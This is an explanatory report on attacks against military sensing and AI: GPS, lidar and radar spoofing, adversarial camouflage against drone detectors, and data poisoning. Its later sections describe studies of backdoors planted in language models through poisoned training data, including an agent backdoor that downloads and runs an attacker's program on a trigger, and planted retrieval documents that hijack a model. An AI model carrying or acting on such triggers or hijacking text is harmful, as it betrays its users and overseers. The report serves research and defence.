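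US officials blamed a malfunction. A senior military official said there was no sign of jamming or a cyber attack, according to ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011). A Pentagon spokesman later said there was no evidence of "hostile activity of any kind", ABC News reported. After a ten-week CIA review, a congressional official familiar with the review told Fox News that the cause was "a U.S. technical problem". A former intelligence official said that one of the drone's three main data streams had started sending its operator bad information. Investigators wondered whether this had led the operator to land the drone by mistake, but they could not reproduce the fault.

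Iran's account would explain the fairly gentle landing, and it is consistent with what was publicly known about drones at the time. News Tribune cites what appears to be a US Air Force advisory report from April 2011, which called communications links a "primary target of the adversary". But *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (Owano, 2011) reports that some GPS specialists considered the method technically possible but were not confident in Iran's account. American aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by its motion sensors, which would make a false GPS signal less effective. Both governments also had reasons to prefer their own version, since Iran wanted credit for beating American technology and the United States had little interest in publicizing a weakness. Without the flight data, the case cannot show that anyone has captured a military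 drone by spoofing.

### False returns to lidar and radar

Spoofing can also create false surroundings. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections, and radar does the same with radio waves. If a reflection returns after time t, the object is at distance ct/2, where c is the speed of light. An attacker who sends back an imitation pulse can therefore control the apparent distance through the pulse's timing. A shift of one nanosecond moves a lidar point by 15 centimetres, and a shift of one microsecond moves a radar echo by 150 metres.

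A false lidar return can make a robotic truck brake for an obstacle that isn't there. It can also hide a real obstacle, because some lidars keep only the strongest reflection from each direction, and a strong false pulse replaces the weaker genuine one. University researchers have produced both effects on lidars made for self-driving cars. Spoofing the lidar on a moving vehicle is harder than spoofing GPS, since the attacker has to aim light at a small sensor and match its timing, whereas one radio transmitter can affect every GPS receiver in a wide area.

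Radar deception is much older. In July 1943, British bombers dropped strips of aluminium foil over Hamburg, and their echoes filled German radar screens. Modern aircraft can carry equipment that records an incoming radar pulse and transmits a copy. In one standard technique, the copy at first coincides with the aircraft's real echo but is stronger, so the radar tracks the copy instead. The equipment then delays each copy slightly more than the last, which draws the radar's tracking away from the aircraft. As with the slow GPS drift, no single step is large enough to look wrong.

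A defender can detect some false signals by checking whether they are physically consistent. A moving object changes the frequency of its echo, so a radar can compare the speed implied by the frequency with the speed at which the distance is changing. In a crude fake echo the two speeds disagree, although better equipment can make them match. In lidar data, a solid object should hide whatever is behind it, so a "truck" with visible ground behind it is suspicious. Lidar makers can also vary the timing of the pulses so that an attacker can't easily predict when to reply. A vehicle can also check a lidar obstacle against its camera, though an enemy may have found a way to make the camera misread the same object.

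### Readings altered after the sensor

An intruder who is already inside the drone's software can change the satellite reading on its way from the receiver to the filter, without transmitting anything. The receiver still calculates the right position, but the filter gets a different one. No test of the radio signal will detect this, because the signal is genuine.

This intruder may also be able to evade the averaging test. A radio spoofer changes the satellite reading but not the motion sensor readings, so the two disagree and the residuals are biased in one direction. An intruder who can alter both can make them fit the same false flight path. The predictions then match the readings, the residuals look like ordinary noise, and no test of the residuals will reveal the attack, however many it averages.

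One defence is for each sensor to sign its readings cryptographically, so that the filter can detect any change made on the way. This fails if the intruder controls the sensor's software, because the sensor will then sign false readings. It also doesn't protect the filter's output, so an intruder who can edit the finished position estimate doesn't need to touch the sensors. The estimate therefore needs to be compared with a source that the intruder cannot reach, such as a ground radar that tracks the drone separately.

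### Authentication, antennas and cameras

Authentication makes satellite signals harder to forge. Military GPS uses secret codes that an enemy cannot imitate without the keys, and Europe's Galileo system adds a cryptographic code to its civilian messages so that receivers can check that Galileo sent them. Neither method prevents jamming from blocking the signal. An enemy can also record genuine signals and rebroadcast them a moment later, which changes the position a receiver calculates and does not require forging any code. A receiver with an accurate clock may detect the delay, but cheap drones rarely have such a clock.

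An antenna with several elements helps against both jamming and spoofing. Genuine satellite signals come from many parts of the sky, while a single spoofer's signals all come from one direction. The antenna can detect that shared direction and reduce its sensitivity there. Such antennas cost and weigh more, which matters most for drones that armies expect to lose on their first flight.

A drone can also use sensors that work on different physical principles. Reuters notes that most modern airliners have other ways to navigate if GPS fails. A barometer can check a drone's altitude, and motion sensors can track its position through a short stretch of interference. Over a long flight, the motion sensors drift too far to determine the drone's position, so developers have turned to cameras.

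Camera navigation works in two main ways. The software can track how the ground moves between frames, which gives the drone's speed and direction but accumulates errors, or it can match the view below against a stored map, which gives an actual position. Radio jamming affects neither method, but darkness, cloud, snow and open water can make both fail. Several of the stray drones entered Estonian airspace over Lake Peipus and the Gulf of Narva, where map matching would have had few landmarks to use. Shelling can also change the ground until it no longer resembles the map. The software often uses the current position estimate to decide which part of the map to search, so if spoofing has already moved that estimate far enough, it may search the wrong area. Cameras are still the most useful addition for a long-range drone over land because they can correct the motion sensors without a radio signal.

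### How many corrupted sensors a machine can tolerate

If two sensors disagree, the drone knows that something is wrong but not which of them to believe. Control theorists have worked out how many honest sensors it needs to find the right answer. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) models the machine as

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

where x is the true state (such as position and speed), A describes how it changes from one moment to the next, y is the list of sensor readings, C describes what each sensor measures and e is what the attacker adds. The attacker may add any values to the readings of q sensors and nothing to the rest. The paper treats a link that someone has tampered with as a corrupted sensor, so the result also covers readings that an intruder alters on the way to the filter.

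A theorem shows that a machine can recover its exact state only if fewer than half of its sensors are corrupted. If half or more are corrupted, the attacker can make them all give readings consistent with the same false state, and the machine cannot tell which group of sensors is wrong.

A majority of honest sensors is not always enough to determine a machine's state. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) restates the full condition: if up to q sensors may be corrupted, the readings must still determine the state after any 2q sensors are removed. Suppose a drone has an altimeter and four sensors that measure its horizontal position. Two of the position sensors place it over a bridge, and the other two place it over a road 300 metres away at the same height. Only two of the five sensors are corrupted, but the altimeter gives the same reading in both places, so it cannot show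 which pair is correct. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which five readings fit two different states equally well.

The guarantee of exact recovery also depends on assumptions that a real drone only partly meets. The machine must have an accurate linear model of its own motion, but wind and sharp turns make such models less accurate. The attacker must corrupt the same set of sensors throughout, and the readings must contain no noise. With noise, the machine can only limit the size of its error, and *Secure State Estimation* (2015) derives the tightest limits. A small enough falsification can stay within those limits and go undetected, much as the slow drift stayed within the filter's rejection limit.

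*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that, under certain extra conditions, can recover the exact state even when more than half of the sensors are corrupted. The paper argues that an attacker would find it very hard to make either method fail. The earlier theorem still holds because it concerns recovery from every possible attack, including one in which all the corrupted sensors' readings fit the same plausible false state. The new methods could still help against less coordinated attackers.

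The hardest part of applying the theorem to a drone's design is deciding what counts as a separate sensor. A drone with three satellite receivers and one navigation camera has four sources of position, but a single spoofing transmitter can corrupt all three receivers. A majority vote would then reject the camera's position, which is the only correct one.

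## How can a machine be made to misidentify what it sees?

A drone's vision model can fail to detect a truck parked on a road even when the drone's position data is accurate and nobody has tampered with its camera. An enemy can cause such errors with an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model misidentifies it. This doesn't require any influence over the model's training, unlike a backdoor learned from poisoned images. On a battlefield the enemy usually can't edit the drone's images either, so they use painted patterns, printed patches or decoys to change what the camera sees.

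### Why small changes can flip a classifier

The simplest image classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels the image "vehicle" when the score s is above zero. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. To hide a vehicle, an attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.0001 on average, so 10,000 of them lower it by 1. An image that scored 0.5 now scores −0.5, and the classifier no longer labels it "vehicle". A person would probably see no difference, because 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

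Random noise of the same size does much less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, random changes of 0.01 up or down typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore do well in tests on noisy images and still fail against a deliberate attack.

Modern vision models respond to small changes roughly as linear models do, so the attacker can replace the weights with the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the score. Developers use almost the same calculation in training, but they adjust the parameters to reduce the error, whereas the attacker adjusts the image to increase it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO-accredited air power centre, Alhajjar (2022) attributes the weakness to the methods' designers, who did not have intelligent opponents in mind.

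### From edited images to physical objects

The first attacks edited image files. A physical pattern has to keep working after printing, in changing light and from different angles, so researchers optimise it over many random variations in size, rotation and brightness. They also favour printable colours and smooth patterns, because a camera blurs fine detail at a distance.

The best-known early result is a 3D-printed turtle from 2018 whose surface pattern made an image classifier label it a rifle, showing that a solid object could be an adversarial example. But the classifier only had to name one object close to the camera, while a drone's detector has to find small vehicles in a wide scene before it can label them. Later experiments tried to fool detectors at this harder task, often with a patch, which changes one area of the image as much as the attacker likes and leaves the rest unchanged.

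### Tests on overhead images

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe one of the first such tests from the air in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They trained the YOLOv3 detector on overhead photographs of cars and optimised patches against it with full knowledge of the model. They then printed the patches at about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, put them on the roofs of real cars, and photographed the cars from a tenth floor 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector gives each possible car a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for reporting it. In one example, the patches lowered the scores of two cars from above 0.9 to 0.32 and 0.40. The researchers also laid printed strips on the ground around a car, and its score fell from 0.91 to 0.29.

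Strips on the ground are less reliable outdoors than roof patches, though they seem more convenient. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that strips added to image files cut the detector's scores by 86 percent on average, compared with 73 percent for roof patches. Printed roof patches, however, worked better than printed strips. In field figures that Woo and Lee credit to Du and colleagues, cars in a side street kept 20 to 34 percent of their original score with a roof patch and 43 to 75 percent with strips. Woo and Lee suggest that strips work only when they line up with the car, while a roof patch moves with it. They also found that a roof patch of random colours cut scores in image files by 29 percent, so part of the effect comes from covering the roof.

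In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent result, using the same kind of patch and street scene. A printed roof patch cut an undefended detector's average score from 0.83 to 0.01. Retraining the detector on 780 images of the site helped only partly. It then scored 0.96 on unpatched cars but 0.38 on patched ones, still below the threshold. However, the researchers tested only civilian cars and left out any that were partly hidden.

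Other researchers cover the whole vehicle with a pattern. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tested a camouflage film on a 1:18 scale model. The film defeated three groups of detectors 66 to 73 percent of the time, less often than in simulation. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 percent success, but in a small test that used a projector rather than painted vehicles. Neither test involved mud, dust or a full-sized truck.

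### Distance, angle and weather

A patch covers fewer pixels when it is seen from farther away, which leaves less room for its pattern. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a roof patch like the one Du and colleagues used would fill about 4 by 3 pixels, too few to hold much of a pattern. Their tests at 40 and 60 metres don't establish that satellite imagery is vulnerable, though Du and colleagues see their results as a warning about it. An attacker would probably have to paint a whole large vehicle or the ground around it to fit in an effective pattern.

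The effect of the camera's movement is clearest in simulation, where researchers can vary one condition at a time. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *ALLUDE*, sampled 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method. In 14 of them the detector missed the object even without an attack. In the other 86, the attack succeeded 40 times, or 47 percent, with large differences between camera paths:

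| Camera path | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Fixed, looking down from a raised position | 78% |
| Tight circle around the object | 65% |
| Wide circle around the object | 45% |
| Fixed, in front of the object | 41% |
| Flyover | 20% |

Each row is based on fewer than 25 cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A reconnaissance drone usually moves, and a pattern that fools the detector from one position often fails from the next. The simulation also counted an attack as successful if the detector's accuracy fell below half, so the detector may still have found the object in some frames, and one such frame can be enough for a drone to report a vehicle.

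The type of object made an even larger difference. The attacks hid all eight traffic lights and four of eight cars, but only one of ten pedestrians. Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise people mainly by their outline, which a surface pattern can't easily disrupt. For a similar reason, vehicle camouflage works less well from low angles. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that visible tyres help a detector recognise a car, while a view from above shows little except painted surfaces. Paint that hides a truck from a drone may therefore fail to hide it from a robot on the ground.

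Weather had no significant effect in the 86 cases, but the attacker had optimised each pattern for the weather in which it was tested. Real paint stays the same when the weather changes, so Phute and colleagues also tested fixed patterns on one car in nine conditions. One published pattern hid the car in all nine, while another worked at night but failed at noon and in light rain.

Most surprisingly, the detector's accuracy on a car painted with a random, unoptimised pattern fell from 1.00 at noon to 0.10 at dusk and 0 at night, although it found the unpainted car every time. A test of adversarial paint in poor light therefore needs a random pattern for comparison. Otherwise, researchers may credit the optimisation with an effect that any busy pattern would have.

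Patches can work even on moving objects. Wang and colleagues put them on palm-sized toy cars, using pull-back motors to create motion blur, and the undefended detector's score fell from 0.92 to 0.11.

### Attacks without access to the model

An enemy rarely has a copy of a drone's vision model, but they can train a substitute and optimise a pattern to fool it. The pattern will often fool the real model too, because models trained on similar images tend to rely on similar features.

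In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters. Their classifier labelled 73 percent of unaltered images correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the model reduced this to 8 percent. An attacker with neither the training data nor the model's design still reduced it to 18 percent, so secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. However, the attacker directly edited tiny images from a public dataset, which is much easier than painting a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues also caution that results will vary between models.

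More recent tests show that attacks transfer unevenly between detectors. *VFACamou* (2026) reports attack scores of 40 to 96 out of 100 across eight detectors for its new method, and 0.1 to 48 for an older one. In Wang and colleagues' work, a patch optimised against one detector remained effective after the defender retrained that detector. The patch had much less effect on a smaller detector of a newer design, whose score fell only from 0.66 to 0.55, still above the threshold, so the drone would have reported the car.

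To test a pattern on the real model, attackers need to see the model's output, but they cannot see what a drone overhead has detected. They may therefore drive a painted truck towards the bridge without knowing whether the paint works. They could find out by testing the paint on a captured drone's model.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems are often more practical than adversarial examples if the attacker has access. For example, an intruder could delete "two armoured vehicles" from the drone's report without having to paint the vehicles.

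### A second type of sensor

Paint that fools a colour camera does not hide the heat of an engine from a thermal camera or change the shape that a lidar measures. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining different types of sensor. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose an attack hides a truck from a drone's colour camera 80 percent of the time and from its thermal camera 50 percent of the time, independently. If the drone reports a vehicle when either camera detects one, it misses the truck 40 percent of the time. If it requires both cameras to detect one, it misses the truck 90 percent of the time, which is worse than using the thermal camera alone. But the either-camera rule makes decoys more effective, because a decoy has to fool only one camera.

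A second sensor also helps less if the attacker can affect both. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* includes a simulated attack that altered both the colour image and the depth readings. Mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell from 0.90 to 0.50, or to 0.57 with a simple defence. The result comes from only 20 tests, and altering two sets of readings in a simulation is easier than building one object that fools both sensors.

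### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

Armory is a public testing platform that came out of Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. According to DARPA, GARD sought defences against broad categories of attack. It planned to test these defences in set scenarios because the usual measures of robustness were often simplistic and might have little to do with security. Its researchers also released a toolbox for developers and a dataset for comparing defences. In March 2024, DARPA said it had handed capabilities from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office (DefenseScoop, 2024).

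Some simple defences scored poorly in GARD's public results. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, one patch attack succeeded 99 percent of the time against a detector, with or without a defence. A second attack succeeded 56 percent of the time without the defence and 61 percent with it. These defences are baselines for other researchers to beat, so the figures don't show how well GARD's best methods work.

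The follow-up programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a red team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions. DARPA's stated reason is that researchers have usually tested these attacks in controlled conditions and have not demonstrated them in operational settings. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that nobody had fully explored how an enemy might combine different kinds of attack to cause harm on the battlefield.

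DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists two test vehicles: a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider effects on several sensors and can combine cyber attacks with physical objects. This is a better test than a patch on a parked car, but DARPA's descriptions of SABER cover its plans rather than its results.

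### Training a model to resist attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. For each image, a program searches for the change δ, within a permitted set Δ, that causes the largest error. It then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that error:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ, θ), y) ]

Here L measures the error, x is the image and y is the correct label. After many rounds, the model relies less on features that small changes can reverse.

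The protection mainly covers the changes in Δ, so a model trained against faint noise over the whole image may still fail against a bright patch. The method also needs a lot of data and can reduce accuracy on ordinary images, by up to 20 percent in work that Wang and colleagues cite. When they tried it on their detector with a few hundred images, training was unstable and the results were bad in every setting. Armies may face the same shortage of data, since they often have few labelled pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles.

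Wang and colleagues' own defence, ARMOR, is simpler. During training, it blacks out the background of some images and puts patches of random colours on the cars, so that the model learns to recognise a car despite a patch. With a printed patch, the detector's average score was 0.75, compared with 0.38 after ordinary retraining. When the attacker knew about the defence and optimised patches against it digitally, the score fell to 0.62, and the most effective variant lowered it to 0.48, just below the threshold. On blurred toy cars without patches, however, the detector trained with ARMOR did worse than the one with ordinary retraining, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.95.

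### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Attackers have often found ways around defences that looked good in tests, so researchers want guarantees. Randomised smoothing provides one. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than

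R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so with σ = 0.5, R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between the two labels. If noisy copies land on the right side of a flat boundary 90 percent of the time, the original image must be 1.28 standard deviations from it, which is again 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. A boundary of any other shape would be at least as far from the image. In practice, the software estimates pA and pB from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. The guarantee is also only that the label will stay the same, so it doesn't help if the label was wrong to begin with.

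The radius measures total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, a total of 0.64 allows a change of only 0.0064 per pixel. The attack on the linear classifier changed every pixel by 0.01, for a total of 1, so the guarantee does not cover it even though the change was barely visible.

A painted vehicle is much further outside the radius. If the vehicle covers 500 of the 10,000 pixels and the paint changes each by 0.5, the total change is 0.5 × √500, or about 11.2, more than 17 times the radius. To cover a change that large with the same probabilities, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of almost 9, which would leave nothing recognisable in an image whose brightness runs only from 0 to 1. The theorem is correct, but it covers faint changes anywhere in the image, not the large, local changes that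 paint makes.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, a detector with randomised smoothing scored 0.91 on bare cars but only 0.46 on cars with a patch of random colours, even though the patch was not an attack. The researchers also consider smoothing impractical for video because it needs thousands of classifications for each frame.

### Are ordinary camouflage and decoys cheaper?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial patterns for hiding objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because ordinary methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. A camouflage net works against any model and also hides a vehicle from people. An adversarial pattern may cost little to print, but designing one takes skill, data and some idea of which model the enemy uses.

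The pattern can also stop working at any time. In June 2026, Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* that Russian vehicles in Ukraine had appeared in bold patterns like the "dazzle" paint of First World War ships. The patterns might hide them from Ukrainian drones, but AI experts said that any vivid pattern would work only for a short time. Once the other side notices the paint, it can photograph the vehicles and retrain its model, although this protects only the drones that receive the update. The paint also makes the truck easier to spot for anyone watching the video.

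Decoys cause the opposite error by making the detector report a vehicle that isn't there. An inflatable tank beside the bridge could hold up the convoy or draw an expensive missile. In large numbers, decoys can also take up so much of the analysts' time that the analysts stop trusting the system. The law of war generally allows such ruses. Finabel (2025), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, argues that decoys become more important as detection improves and that Western forces have invested too little in them. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later work, so their report gives more support for using ordinary concealment than for using decoys.

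Adversarial patterns do have one advantage over decoys. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, people review only what the software has detected, so a decoy has to fool both the machine and a person. No one reviews a truck that the detector misses, however strange its paint looks. A pattern also works on a moving vehicle, where a net is awkward.

For most armies, camouflage nets and decoys are still a better choice than adversarial patterns, because they don't depend on knowing the enemy's model and the evidence for the patterns comes mostly from simulations and civilian cars. Adversarial patterns make more sense for a force that has captured one of its opponent's drones, especially if nobody watches the drones' full video.

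## How does corrupted data get into a system and spread?

Corrupted data can cause errors for months in every system that uses it, whereas a painted truck fools a drone only while the truck is in view. An enemy can corrupt the examples a model learns from, the file that stores the finished model, or the records a system looks up while running.

False training examples have no effect until developers train a model on them, and removing the fault may then require retraining. An altered model file causes errors as soon as a drone loads it, but the army can restore a clean copy if it kept one. A false record, such as a map entry that shows a minefield as safe ground, can mislead people within seconds. The entry is easy to correct, but other systems may have copied it before the correction.

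INSS, an Israeli security think tank, calls all of these data poisoning, although the term usually covers only training data. It points out that poisoned data can mislead people who never see it. Propaganda, by contrast, works only on people who come across it.

### Poisoning with false and true labels

The simplest way to poison training data is to change the labels. Suppose a training set has 100,000 images, of which 200 show a particular missile launcher. If an attacker relabels 120 of those as "civilian lorry", most of the launcher images are now mislabelled, although the attacker has changed only 0.12 percent of the set. The model will probably learn to classify the launcher as a lorry. In a test set where the launcher is equally rare, that mistake lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so testers who look only at overall accuracy would miss it.

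Someone reviewing the labels could catch this, since a launcher labelled as a lorry is visibly wrong. An attacker can get past this check by poisoning the set with correctly labelled images. They slightly alter pictures of real lorries so that people see no difference but the model's internal measurements resemble those of a launcher. During training, the model learns that such measurements mean "lorry", so it later labels the launcher as a lorry.

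In 2018, Ali Shafahi and colleagues poisoned a model with a single altered image when only part of an existing model was being retrained. But when Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues compared several poisoning attacks under the same conditions in 2021, they found that success depended heavily on the experimental set-up. An attacker who doesn't know how an army trains its models therefore can't count on poisoning to work.

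Attackers can easily tamper with public data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an older finding that an attacker could poison 0.01 percent of the 400 million web images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for about $60. The collection is a list of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address can change the picture that developers later download from it.

An army's own footage is harder to tamper with, but the enemy can still influence what it shows. If developers retrain a drone's model on video from the front, the enemy can park mock-ups there and hope that someone labels them as real vehicles.

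### How a model learns a backdoor

An attacker can create a backdoor by using poisoned examples to teach the model to respond to a trigger. For instance, a drone's model might report every armoured vehicle correctly except those with a yellow panel on the bonnet. Tests without the panel would not reveal the fault. The attacker chooses the trigger in advance, so it can be large and simple, unlike an adversarial pattern, which depends on weaknesses the model already has.

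Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean training data can strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The other training images showed 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the right labels. The network classified only 9.8 percent of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7" when they carried the patch. The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch and trained the network again. The figure rose to 60.5 percent, while the network almost never misclassified an unpatched digit as 7.

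A simple model explains why. Let a be how strongly the network links the digits 0 to 4 with the label "7", and b how strongly it links the patch with that label. Each poisoned image has both features, so it teaches the network only that

a + b = 1

The network can satisfy this without using the patch at all, and the way it trains favours the digits as the explanation. A clean image has the same digits without the patch and without the label "7", which adds

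a = 0

The patch must then account for the whole effect, so b = 1. The clean images provided the contrast the network needed to learn the trigger.

The same thing happened in a language model. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with any of them. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, it answered in German for 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Transmission through unrelated data like this is known to work only if both copies start from the same model, but the digit experiment did not require this.

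### The 250-document study

Large language models train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 percent, which is an enormous amount for a large model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on the standard amount of text, about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. The others, all from the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice as much. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every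 combination three times.

The researchers planted a harmless behaviour. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the backdoor worked if a model wrote normally until the phrase appeared and then produced gibberish too. The researchers measured how unpredictable the model's text became, and an increase of 50 on their scale meant the text had noticeably deteriorated.

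The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, where the increase exceeded 200, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Raising the number of clean examples in fine-tuning from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, likely because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the response.

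### Does the result extend to dangerous behaviour?

Anthropic describes the planted backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, but they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

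A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program when it encountered a trigger, an ordinary-looking file path. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then trained the models further on clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

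The backdoor survived in all three models. The researchers tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the harmful command at least once. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 13 percent of prompts for the smallest model, 52 percent for the middle one and 93 percent for the largest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

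This result is more serious than gibberish, but the attack also needed far more poisoned documents: about 500,000, a share of 0.1 percent. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 in a test with a different trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 20 percent to 1.4 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because that test used a single training run, but the drop is too large to support the claim that 250 documents are enough for every behaviour.

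Poisoning seems to need fewer examples during fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant a hidden action in an agent. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up about half of the data, but it commonly did with about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, although the number needed differed greatly between behaviours and stages of training. If poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour would appear without the trigger and reveal the backdoor.

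All of these language models are much smaller than the best current ones. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size while the amount of poisoned data stayed the same. Among military systems, the findings apply most directly to the commercial language models in Maven and GenAI.mil. A drone's vision model usually learns from a smaller, more closely supervised set of images that fewer outsiders can access.

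### Altered model files and planted records

An attacker who can replace a model file doesn't need to tamper with anyone's training data. They can train a backdoor into a copy of a popular open model and publish it under a similar name, or swap the file on a contractor's server. An army can detect the swap by comparing the file with a fingerprint of the original, but this won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original. Hu and colleagues' result suggests that an army can't rely on further training with clean data to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model.

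Planted records can corrupt a language model's answers without being in its training data, because many models now search a store of documents before answering questions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an earlier experiment in which five false documents per question made such a system give the attacker's answer more than 90 percent of the time. False information was enough to make the attack work, but a planted document can also contain text that hijacks the model.

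Some military data stores include material that outsiders can contribute. According to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, Maven analyzes information from data brokers and social media as well as from satellites and drones. An enemy can post on social media without breaking into a military network.

### How fusion multiplies one falsehood

Fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate. This reduces errors when the sources are independent, but when they are not, it can make a single false report appear almost certain.

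Suppose that before any report arrives, the odds that armoured vehicles are at the bridge are 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent. A report of vehicles is four times as likely if they are there as if they aren't (say 80 percent compared with 20 percent). Each independent report therefore multiplies the odds by 4:

new odds = (1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

Odds of 64 to 9 correspond to a probability of 64/73, or 88 percent. But if all three reports repeat the same observation, the second and third add no information. The odds are then only 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or 31 percent.

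| Reports received | Confidence if all are independent | Confidence if all are copies of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% |
| 5 | 99% | 31% |

Copies of a single report can look like independent evidence. The drone reports two vehicles, a brigade mentions them in its intelligence summary, and an allied headquarters reads the summary and puts them on its map. The decision-support system then receives a sensor report, a text document and a map symbol from three different organisations. If it treats them as separate evidence, an enemy who forged only the drone's report has made the operator 88 percent sure. The system's own conclusion can also return to it through an ally's database and raise its confidence again.

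Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, is a cautious method for combining estimates when engineers don't know how much the sources overlap. It gives the estimates weights that add up to one. Applying the same idea to the bridge would give each of the three reports a weight of one third, so that together they multiply the odds by 4 instead of 64. This prevents overconfidence, but if the reports were independent, the operator would see a probability of 31 percent when the evidence justified 88 percent.

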